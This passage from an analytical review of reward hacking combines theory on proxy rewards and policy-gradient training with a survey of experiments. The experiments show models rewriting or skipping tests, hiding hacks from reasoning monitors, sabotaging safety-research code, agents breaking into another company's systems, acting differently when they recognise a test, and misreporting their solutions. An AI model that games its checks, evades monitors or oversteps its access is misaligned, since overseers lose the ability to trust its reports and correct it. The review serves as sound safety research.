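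Natural policy gradient, one choice of M, has a cleaner guarantee. It measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes, rather than how much the parameters change. For a choice among separate actions, this makes the inner product equal to the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy, which can't be negative if both rewards rank the actions in the same order. But the method requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this impractical for large language models.

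### The three-action proxy under training

The hackable proxy with one wrong number had rewards (1, 0.5, 0) instead of the true rewards (1, 0.6, 0). Although this proxy is hackable, training on it with exact gradients and a separate logit for each action can't lower the true return on the way to "always choose a".

Write p_i for the probability of action i, R_i and P_i for its true and proxy rewards, and J_R and J_P for the two returns. The gradient of the proxy return with respect to the logit of action i is p_i(P_i − J_P), and the true return has the matching formula. Multiplying the two and adding up gives the rate at which the true return changes as training follows the proxy:

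Σ p_i² (R_i − J_R)(P_i − J_P).

The sum has one term for each action.

- The term for a is p_a²(0.4p_b + p_c)(0.5p_b + p_c), which is at least 0.2 p_a²p_b².
- The term for b is p_b²(0.6p_c − 0.4p_a)(0.5p_c − 0.5p_a). It is negative only when p_c is between two thirds of p_a and all of it. It is lowest when p_c is five sixths of p_a, and is never below −0.0084 p_a²p_b².
- The term for c is p_c² J_R J_P, which is never negative.

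The true return rises at every moment from any starting policy that gives all three actions some probability, because the gain from a is at least 23 times the largest possible loss from b.

The inversion found earlier ran from (0.17, 0.63, 0.20) to the uniform policy, a change that lowers the probability of b. Training that starts at the first policy takes probability from c instead, and initially gives about three quarters of it to a and a quarter to b, so no gradient step makes that change.

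The angle between the gradients, measured in logits, is about 7 degrees at the uniform policy and approaches 20 degrees at worst, when the policy nearly always chooses b. If Adam's rescaling were the only change, the true return could fall only if Adam magnified the step for b's logit at least 24 times as much as the step for a's.

This proof covers only one small proxy, and a small change can break the result. In the previous example, a larger error in the value of b was enough to push the angle past 90 degrees. The proof does establish that a proxy can be hackable everywhere yet harmless under a particular training procedure.

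### An action that training rarely samples

Both proxies so far give the highest reward to the action that is best under the true reward. Suppose we add a fourth action, d, to the example with the harmless proxy. This action represents a serious exploit, with a proxy reward of 2, a true reward of −1, and a starting probability of one in a million. The policy that always chooses d is the best under the proxy and the worst under the true reward.

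Real training estimates gradients from actions the network has sampled. If d's probability stayed fixed, the chance of drawing it at least once would be about 10% in 100,000 draws, 63% in a million and over 99.99% in ten million. A small experiment is therefore much less likely to draw d than a large production run, and a developer who tests a proxy at small scale may never see the problem.

But the probability of d changes during training, and at first it falls, which helps. Suppose a, b and c start equally likely and every action has its own logit. As training raises the logit of a, the other actions lose probability. By the time a reaches 90%, after about 15 units of training time (a unit is ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1), the probability of d has fallen to about 0.4 in a million. This happens even with exact gradients, which take every action into account, because the gradient for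 d's logit is proportional to d's probability. Even if a policy that nearly always chooses a happens to draw d once, that draw raises d's probability by only about a fifth at that learning rate.

Exact gradient training would still eventually reach d. A rough calculation puts the switch to d at around 10^15 units of training time, because the last remnants of b and c keep pushing up the logit of a, which holds d down. The true return would then fall from nearly 1 to nearly −1. A convergence theorem would correctly predict this outcome, but it would take too long for anyone to observe.

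Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. If an output with a mediocre reward starts out much more likely than the best output, policy gradient first concentrates on the mediocre one. It can then take arbitrarily long to reach the best output if that output starts out rare enough. They treat this delay as an obstacle to learning, which it is when the reward is correct. When the best output under the proxy reward is an exploit, the same delay keeps training from reaching it.

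### Raising a probability without sampling the action

A network doesn't have a separate logit for each action. It computes all of them from shared parameters, so an update based on one action changes the others. Shang and colleagues describe this for policies in which each output y has a list of features φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of those features with the parameters. Under exact gradient training, the logit of y changes at the rate

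p(y)A(y)|φ(y)|² + Σ p(z)A(z) φ(z) · φ(y), summed over all other outputs z,

where A is the advantage, meaning an output's proxy reward minus the current average. The first part depends on how likely y itself is. The sum does not. If a common, well-rewarded output has features in common with y, training raises the logit of y even if the network never produces it.

For example, suppose d has the features of a at double strength, plus one of its own that makes it rare at the start. Here a could be mild flattery and d shameless flattery. Each time training raises the logit of a, it raises the logit of d by twice as much. By the time a reaches 90%, the probability of d is about 19 in a million, compared with 0.4 in a million with separate logits. Without a single example of the exploit d, training on ordinary behaviour has raised the chance of drawing it at least once in the next 100,000 tries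 to about 85%.

Conversely, if d's features point away from those of a, learning a suppresses d faster. So generalisation can protect or endanger the true return, and we can't tell which from an exploit's starting probability.

A theorem by Shang and colleagues limits the damage from improbable outputs. It compares training on two rewards that differ only on a set of outputs with low starting probability. For any chosen time T, the two runs produce nearly the same policy up to T if that probability is small enough. The required probability shrinks exponentially as T grows, so the theorem justifies ignoring d over a long run only if d starts out extremely improbable. I applied the bound to d with separate logits, halving the rewards because the theorem requires them to lie between −1 and 1. If d starts at one in a million and the two policies may differ by at most 1% in total variation (the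 largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the guarantee holds only until about T = 1. Learning a takes about 30 units on this scale, and d would have to start with a probability of around 10^−132 for the guarantee to last that long. The bound is this weak partly because it has to hold for every arrangement of features, including unfavourable ones.

Some evidence suggests that real networks learn behaviour they rarely or never sampled at the start. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems on which a language model had failed in all eight of its initial attempts, and training eventually produced a correct answer to about 65% of them. But a model with a 5% chance of success fails all eight attempts about two thirds of the time, so the initial model could probably have solved many of these problems with more attempts. Training also removes behaviour. On the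 benchmarks in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the questions that models answered correctly only before training outnumbered those they answered correctly only after it, given the same number of samples.

### Slow rewards and helpful errors

How far training gets in a fixed time depends on how strongly the proxy distinguishes between the outputs the current policy tends to produce. Razin and colleagues measure this by the variance of the proxy reward over those outputs. They prove that if the variance is low, the expected value of any reward function takes a long time to rise by a given amount. The lower bound on that time grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes the bound ten times larger. Their proof covers neural networks that generate text token by token, but it assumes exact gradients and a very small learning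 rate.

The theorem limits how fast the true return can improve. Because it applies to any reward function, including the true reward multiplied by −1, it equally limits how fast the true return can fall. If a proxy gives nearly the same reward to everything the network currently outputs, training on it can only slowly improve or worsen the true return. This restricts which policies training can reach, whatever the proxy's errors are. The restriction weakens as soon as training raises the variance of the proxy reward, and a developer who multiplies the rewards by ten to speed up training loses this limit.

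Definition 1 does not account for any of this. Razin and colleagues show that training on a proxy that ranks every output correctly can raise the true return arbitrarily slowly, while training on one that ranks almost every output incorrectly can raise it quickly. They also prove that which of two proxies works better can depend on the starting policy. Their measure of accuracy is based on how a proxy ranks individual outputs, so the three-action proxy would count as perfectly accurate.

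Shang and colleagues show that an error in the proxy reward can help training. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, all others have −1, and the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one. Training on the true reward gets stuck near the mediocre output, while training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 moves directly to the best one. This proxy is hackable over all policies by Theorem 1, yet training on it raises the true return to a high level sooner than training on the true reward does.

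These results apply to the early and middle part of training. Razin and colleagues note that developers usually make only a few passes over their prompts, and that the true return can eventually fall when the proxy is imperfect. The theory also still predicts particular cases poorly. Shang and colleagues used it to design a better test of reward models, but the test's scores correlated below 0.4 with the rise in true reward during training.

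### Which functions gradient training favours

Many different networks can earn the same proxy return, and researchers have separately studied which of them gradient training tends to find. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), including Skalse, studied this for classification with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of data. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from random starts until each made no errors on the training data, then counted how often the copies labelled a set of test examples in each possible way. They compared these frequencies with the probability of getting the same labels by drawing parameters at random and keeping only networks that fit the training data.

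The two sets of probabilities agreed well. They varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny group of simple functions with few errors accounted for most of the probability in both. Adam and other optimisers gave similar results, with small but measurable differences. If this picture is right, training mostly finds the functions that fill the largest volume of parameter space, and most of the functions that a network could represent essentially never appear.

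Later work gives mixed evidence for the volume hypothesis, the claim that functions that generalise well take up more room in parameter space. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis fails for matrix factorisation, a simple stand-in for neural networks, when the network is wide compared with its depth. Experiments had also disagreed, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data explained why. They estimated volumes for image classifiers with up to about 150,000 two-valued parameters, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images. Gradient training generalised better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the data grew. They also point out that the argument of Mingard and colleagues relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, that don't directly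 apply to practical networks.

If something similar holds in reinforcement learning, it rules out a vast number of strange policies, including most of those an adversary might pick to make a proxy fail. I doubt that it rules out the ones that matter, because a simple policy doesn't necessarily have high true return. "Agree with the user" is arguably a simpler rule than "be right". The results are also about networks that start from random parameters and learn from fixed labels, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge, and its own behaviour determines the data it learns from next.

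Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They study an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all parameter settings. Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best possible, and λ measures complexity, which is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings perform almost as well. After n episodes, the learner favours the region of parameter space with the lowest value of

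n × regret + λ × log n.

Complexity matters most when n is small, so the learner begins with simple policies that have high regret and later jumps to complex ones with low regret. The jump happens roughly when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. If an exploit has a λ higher by 10 and regret lower by 0.1, the jump comes after about 650 episodes, or about 1,460 if the difference in regret is only 0.05.

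They tested the prediction on a network that moved a mouse through a grid towards a piece of cheese, which was in the top left corner more often than anywhere else. The network first moved the mouse up and left at random, then towards the corner region, and finally directly to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change while the estimated complexity rose.

The regret in this formula is calculated from whatever reward the developer uses. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the theory would predict that a simple, decent policy can persist for a long time and then suddenly be replaced by a complicated exploit with a higher proxy return. That would fit the abrupt collapses in true reward that Skalse and colleagues cite. But the mouse experiment used the intended reward rather than a flawed proxy, and Elliott and colleagues say that how their idealised learner relates to actual gradient descent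 is still an open problem.

### A policy set that depends on the proxy

Theorem 2 guarantees an interesting unhackable proxy for nearly every finite set of policies, but the set must be fixed before the proxy is chosen. In training, the proxy is chosen first and determines which policies the run passes through. So although a single run passes through only finitely many policies, the theorem does not show that a safe proxy exists for real training.

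Suppose the cleaning robot has a separate logit for each room and starts out cleaning each one with probability 0.9. Training on the true reward [1, 1, 1] raises all three probabilities together, so every policy it produces cleans each room with the same probability p and has a true return of 3p. The proxy [1, 1, −0.5], which penalizes the robot for the water it uses in the kitchen, gives these policies a return of 1.5p. Both returns increase with p, so the proxy ranks these policies correctly and is unhackable on this set.

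A developer who then trains on this proxy gets different policies. The robot learns to clean the attic and bedroom every time and to skip the kitchen. The proxy return rises from 1.35 to nearly 2, and the true return falls from 2.7 to nearly 2. Checking the proxy on policies from another run did not reveal this problem, because none of those policies had stopped cleaning the kitchen.

The developer could find a proxy that is safe on the new list and train on it, but this would produce another list. Repeating the process is not guaranteed to lead to a proxy that is safe for the policies that training on it produces.

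One can prove guarantees about a set of policies that depends on the proxy if the set is small enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that its corrected proxy is unhackable on a set containing only the best policy under that proxy and the reference policy. The best policy's proxy return is by definition at least as high as the reference policy's, so full optimisation doesn't leave the true return lower than the reference policy's. This guarantee is much closer to what a developer wants than unhackability over all policies, but it doesn't cover the policies between those two.

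Another possible fix is to choose the set in advance and include every policy that any proxy could lead to. A developer with twenty candidate proxies could train on each one, save the resulting networks and apply Theorem 2 to the whole collection. But the proxy that the theorem supplies need not be among the twenty, and training on it would produce networks outside the collection. To cover every case, the set would have to include every policy that the network can represent. This set is finite because computers store parameters with limited precision, so Theorem 2 applies to it. But a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the proxy that the proof constructs would be almost indistinguishable from the true reward.

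## What trained networks have been seen to do

Experiments can show which policies training reaches when theory can't list them. Two handwritten policies are enough to prove that an inversion exists, but showing that training reaches the worse one requires a training run. Finding how much true reward was lost also requires measuring it, which many studies don't do. If the network's training data from before reinforcement learning already described a trick, a run that amplifies the trick is weak evidence that training would have discovered it.

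### Hacks that appeared without help

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained networks from random starting parameters, so training began without any learned hacks. In one simulation, the network drives a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The proxy is the average speed of all the cars, and the true reward depends on their average commute time. Smaller networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car never finished its commute.

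Training reached the policies of both the small and large networks, which form an inversion, and the researchers could measure the loss of true reward. In some of the five settings where they saw hacking, the true reward fell abruptly once networks passed a certain size or level of ability. A developer who extrapolated from small networks would have expected it to improve.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe hacks that OpenAI found while training a large reasoning model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). The model wrote code, and the proxy was whether the code passed a set of tests. Because of bugs in the set-up, the model could end the program with a success signal before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that made the testing software skip them.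 Both tricks worked on nearly every task, and the model came to use them systematically.

This case shows the inversion plainly, since a program that quits early earns full marks whether or not it works, and training clearly reached a policy that writes such programs. It is less clear how much true reward was lost, because OpenAI had no exact true reward to compare with and relied on a second language model to spot the hacks. That monitor caught 95% of them when it could read the trained model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

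After the monitor's verdict was added to the reward and the model was trained enough on it, the model kept hacking at a significant rate but stopped mentioning its intentions. The penalty created a new proxy, under which a hidden hack scored better than an open one.

Google accidentally ran much the same experiment when a penalty meant for shortcuts was also applied to a model's written reasoning, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning,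 the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout.

Most of the 61% fall may have come from the model using fewer suspicious words per hack, rather than from a drop in openly discussed hacks. If hacks became more common in proportion to the solution features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

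Neither company reported how much these hacks reduced true reward. Both results show that when a developer counts hacks by reading the model's reasoning, training may already have made that count unreliable.

### Hacks that researchers described in advance

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used coding environments from the company's production training runs. The researchers chose environments they knew had loopholes and told the model about the hacks beforehand, either in a prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. The proxy was again a set of tests. Reinforcement learning then made hacking routine, with rates above 99% in some runs.

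Because of this preparation, the experiment doesn't show how often models discover such hacks unaided in production training. The researchers wanted to find out what else changes once a model hacks, and they found that a lot does. When they asked the trained model to help with code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Further training on human feedback only partly helped. The Decoder reports that the model appeared aligned in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks.

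None of this sabotage counts towards the true return in the training environment, where the only harm was code that didn't work. An inversion that seems to do little harm in training can therefore do more harm elsewhere, which a comparison of returns on the training tasks would not show.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tried both kinds of preparation on four smaller models. In one version, the prompt described three ways to hack the tests, with wording that ranged from asking for hacks to forbidding them. In the other, the models learned about the testing environment from synthetic documents, and the prompt during reinforcement learning did not mention hacking. All four models learned to hack in both versions. Forbidding the hacks delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often disguised what the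 code was doing.

One of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could still identify the three tricks as reward hacks after training, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

Training seems to find a hack if the model already knows about it, at least when the hack is easy and earns full reward. Current language models easily acquire such knowledge, because their training text contains plenty of discussion of reward hacking.

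### A few bad examples before training

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on whether a hack needs a seed. Its task has a proxy reward and a true reward, both exact and easy to compute. The model gets a list of numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It works with two files, one for the solution and one containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. The model can edit both files, so it can pass the test by solving the problem, changing the problem or rewriting the test.

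Khalifa and colleagues count an answer as a hack only if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. This definition avoids a weakness of many studies, which rely on a monitor to judge what the model was trying to do.

They first trained eight language models with reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. Only two learned to hack the proxy. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although their proxy had the same loopholes and was just as hackable.

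They then added a common step before reinforcement learning, training the models to imitate a stronger one. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Sometimes o4-mini had cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter let those attempts through because it checked only the proxy. About 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) were hacks, which was enough to change the outcome of the reinforcement learning that followed.

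| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | No examples | 60.7% hacks |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No examples | Did not learn to hack |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Examples, 1.2% of them hacks | 96.3% hacks |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Same examples with the hacks removed | Almost no hacks, about 78% solved |
| Llama3.1-8B | Examples, 1.2% of them hacks | Almost no hacks |

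The three rows for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have the same network architecture, proxy and reinforcement learning method. They differ only in the policy from which reinforcement learning starts, and this difference determines whether training reaches the hack. Definition 1 gives the same result in all three cases.

If 96.3% of answers are hacks, at most 3.7% can be correct, compared with about 78% when the hacking examples were missing. Some models stopped using correct methods they had already learned. The proxy gives the same reward for rewriting the test as for solving the problem, and rewriting the test always works.

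Seeding did not make every model hack. Llama3.1-8B was given the same hacks but never used them, and two smaller models hacked in fewer than 20% of their answers. To check whether such models had been given too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues prepared small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking started sooner when the share was higher. Llama3.2-3B, one of the two smaller models mentioned above, now reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every share.

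The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B reached a hacking rate of about 60% with no preparation, but in the runs where 5% of the examples were hacks, the model levelled off at about 19%. One possible reason is that the other 95% of the examples taught it to solve the problems, which left less to gain from hacking.

The preparation also affected which hack the model learned. The seeded 7B model nearly always rewrote the test so that everything passed. The 3B model that had learned to hack by reinforcement alone never edited the test, and instead changed the target to a number it could reach. Both policies have a high proxy return and a low true return, but only the first interferes with the code that computes the reward.

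The hacking carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, hacks rose from 4% to 41% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests over the two stages of training. Most of these hacks copied expected answers into the code, which the model had not learned to do from the arithmetic task. A language model judged which solutions were hacks, so the figures are less exact than those for the arithmetic task.

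Stopping a hack does not necessarily restore the true reward. When Khalifa and colleagues added a strict instruction not to modify the tests, hacking fell below 20%, but the share of problems solved fell to zero. The hacking rate alone would have made this look like a success.

### When hacking takes over a training run

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that how often a model hacks before reinforcement learning doesn't reliably predict how soon hacking becomes frequent during training. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and noted the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Some models with a higher starting rate took much longer to reach that point. Others hardly hacked at first, then found the loophole and quickly came to depend on it.

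Most of the runs used a loophole in how the tests worked. The model was told that a function called run_tests would check its solution, but was not shown the function. It could write its own version, and earned the full reward if its solution passed either the real tests or that version. In the other runs, the model could see a few example tests and earn the full reward by writing their expected answers into the program.

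In the second set-up, the most common way to pass only the example tests was an honest mistake. Copying the expected answers was much rarer at first, but it eventually dominated. Copying works on any problem with visible answers, so reinforcing it on one problem helps on many others, an advantage that an honest mistake that happens to pass on one problem lacks. This fits the earlier calculation in which shared features raised the probability of an exploit the network had never sampled.

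Deng and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem between 16 and 64, and found that more attempts could make hacking take over sooner, as the earlier sampling calculation suggests. Moving from easy problems to hard ones, a common way to organise training, also tended to make hacking take over earlier. The researchers suggest that this order groups the hard problems at the end, where correct solutions are too rare to compete much with hacks.

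They then built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, hack or fail each problem, and how an outcome on one problem affects the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict when hacking would take over in the larger one. The simulator's typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the same training set-up. They also used it to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real runs, these orderings delayed the point at which hacking took over by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orderings.

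This is a narrow but encouraging result for anyone hoping for a theory of the path training takes. The simulator's data already included the smaller model exploiting the loophole, so it can predict how fast a known hack spreads but not whether a new one will appear at larger scale. The new orderings only delayed the hacking. The hacking rate also includes cases where the code works but the model wrote a rigged test for it, so it doesn't directly measure lost true reward.

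### What the starting model can already do

Most research on whether reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that the starting model lacks has looked at correct solutions, not hacks. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt got the right answer. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds. The researchers concluded that the training mainly made good answers more likely, and that the original models could already produce those answers.

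Two replies from the same year dispute this. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, and reported gains on problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it made. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues argued that the original models often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the originals.

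The second reply is also a case where training improved the reasoning even though inversions exist. The training used a check on the final answer as a proxy for sound reasoning, and this proxy is hackable because a lucky guess with bad reasoning scores as well as a proof.

Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, their result offers little protection against hacks. It concerns problems that the original model solves at most once in hundreds of attempts. Editing a test or quitting early is easier, and o4-mini did such things unprompted in roughly one attempt in eighty. A limit set by the starting model's abilities rules out difficult exploits, such as those that need a long chain of steps the model can't yet carry out, but not simple ones.

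*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the starting model can matter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several rewards that carried little or no information about correctness, then measured its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark.

| Training reward | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Particular wrong answers | 24.1 |
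| Random | 21.4 |
| Answer in the right format | 13.8 |

A random reward gives every policy the same expected return, which makes it trivial and therefore unhackable. With exact gradients, training on it would leave the network unchanged. But the training algorithm limits how far each update can change a probability, and according to the paper this limit favours answers that are already likely under the model. For this model, those happened to be good answers. It often worked through problems by writing code, which was associated with higher accuracy, and training made it do so more often whatever the reward was.

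Rewarding Qwen for wrong answers raised its accuracy on the benchmark by 24 points, even though this reward is about as misleading on the training problems as a proxy can be. The same rewards did little or nothing for models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, so the gains came from what Qwen had learned before this training.

Some of that earlier learning was probably memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 could often complete MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60% of each, so it had presumably seen them before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards reliably improved the model. These results weaken the claim that bad rewards can teach reasoning, but a proxy's effect can still depend more on the network than on how the proxy ranks policies.

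### Hacks that models left alone

Turner's main evidence that trained models don't pursue reward for its own sake comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic presents it as a controlled study of how specification gaming can develop into worse behavior. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in ways ranging from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then put it in a new environment where it could edit the code that computed its reward.

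Turner writes that the model changed its own reward in 8 of 33,000 trials, but the paper reports 45 of 32,768. In 7 of those 45, the model also edited the tests that would have revealed the change, and Turner's figure is probably based on this smaller count. A comparison model that had not trained on the earlier tasks never changed its reward in 100,000 trials.

The true rate is more than five times Turner's figure, but the model still used the available hack in only about one trial in 728. The researchers were testing what carried over from the earlier tasks, and did not train the model in the final environment. If they had, 10,000 training attempts at that rate would have included about 14 cases of tampering, and reinforcement learning would have rewarded each one. The experiment doesn't show whether the rate would then have stayed low.

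Later results suggest that a low starting rate of hacking may not stay low once training includes the loophole. The seeded model in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment rewrote its test in nearly every answer. This doesn't contradict Turner's prediction, which excludes models that have seen demonstrations.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested the motive more directly. They made two copies of OpenAI's o3 model at each of several stages of a training run that had included no safety training, then trained the copies on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, while in the other copy's documents the preferences were swapped. If both copies write in the style they were taught the grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on what it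 believes will earn reward.

The models increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. The difference stayed small when the documents set other authorities against each other. The effect went beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. The model's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty had little effect on whether it kept the promise early in training, but strongly affected it late in training.

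This is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than anything available in 2024, and it came from ordinary reinforcement learning. It doesn't meet Turner's standard for disproving the prediction, because the models only adapted to the grader's supposed preferences and had no opportunity to change the reward signal. It also doesn't show that true reward fell during training, since a model that tries to satisfy the grader will behave well as long as the grader rewards the right behavior.

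Models also don't use available hacks when they have a better option. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), Gomez gave recent models hard programming problems, some with sound tests and some with tests that were wrong or rejected valid answers. With both kinds of test, the models could copy expected answers or edit the test files. Eight models hacked in 85 of 360 runs (23.6%) on the problems with faulty tests, while the rate with sound tests was close to zero.

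Gomez did no training, and the eight models are not typical, because six others had failed to reach the 8% hacking rate that the study required. Still, comparing the two kinds of problem shows that whether the honest route is blocked predicts hacking far better here than whether a hack is possible, which predicts very little.

Giving the models a written policy against hacking and a tool for reporting broken tests cut the hacking rate to 5.3%. The share of problems they actually solved went from 50.6% to 52.5%, a change within the margin of error. Most of the hacks had therefore not reduced the number of problems solved, presumably because the model either had no honest way to pass or had already solved the problem and then edited an incorrect test. In the arithmetic task, by contrast, reinforcement learning rewarded each hack until hacking replaced solving.

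Blocked tasks can lead to worse outcomes than a few edited tests. Gomez connects the same pattern to a 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were given tasks that were impossible as configured. The agents looked for workarounds and ended up breaking into another AI company's live systems. They had also improvised a message channel, where 93% of their discussion was about 198 previously unsolved tasks that made up 22% of the total.

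### Hacking rates in the newest models

Developers now train against hacking, so tests of finished models show what remains afterward. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI safety company Gray Swan reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

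In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (何, 2026, *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*). All of these companies presumably train on imperfect proxies that are hackable over all policies, so hackability can't explain why the highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. Differences in the environments, the starting models and the training against hacking probably can, but the test doesn't separate their effects.

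An average over scenarios also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model has a specific exploit that a user could trigger reliably.

The choice of scenarios matters even more. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran the same two Anthropic models on different tests, many of which tempt the model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although they had tied on Gray Swan's test.

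In one of these environments, peralice added a line to the prompt stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers a single environment. But if the result holds up, the newest model's low scores partly reflect its ability to recognise a test. Its policy would then behave differently in states that look like tests, and a benchmark made up of such states can't measure the return in other states.

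Some of the remaining cheating is also hard to spot. The runs that the grader had marked as cheating looked like false alarms when peralice first read them. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference was large enough to change what the solutions did.

In a 2026 review of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its own pre-release checks had similarly failed to reveal how severe the misbehaviour was. The company also expects reward hacking in reinforcement learning to become harder to reduce as models advance.

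## When an imperfect reward can be tolerated

Low hacking rates in past training runs don't guarantee anything about the next one. To turn "training never reaches the bad policies" into a guarantee, a developer would have to show three things about the proxy in use:

1. Training on this proxy can only produce policies within some known limit.
2. Inversions among those policies are absent, or too small to matter.
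3. The limit still holds if training runs longer or the model becomes more capable.

Even a small neighbourhood of a reference policy contains some inversions, so expecting none is unrealistic. Graded results instead bound how much true return a developer can lose, given some fact about how far the proxy and the true reward disagree. Establishing that fact is usually the hard part.

### Correlation under a reference policy

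Laidlaw and colleagues note that designers usually choose a proxy that correlates with the goal under the ordinary behaviour they have in mind. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. Their definition of a proxy therefore requires only a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere.

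Such a proxy counts as hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This is much more lenient than Definition 1. For example, the three-action proxy with rewards (1, 0.5, 0) in place of (1, 0.6, 0) is hackable under Definition 1. With a uniform reference policy, it is not hackable under this definition, because maximising it leads to the best action.

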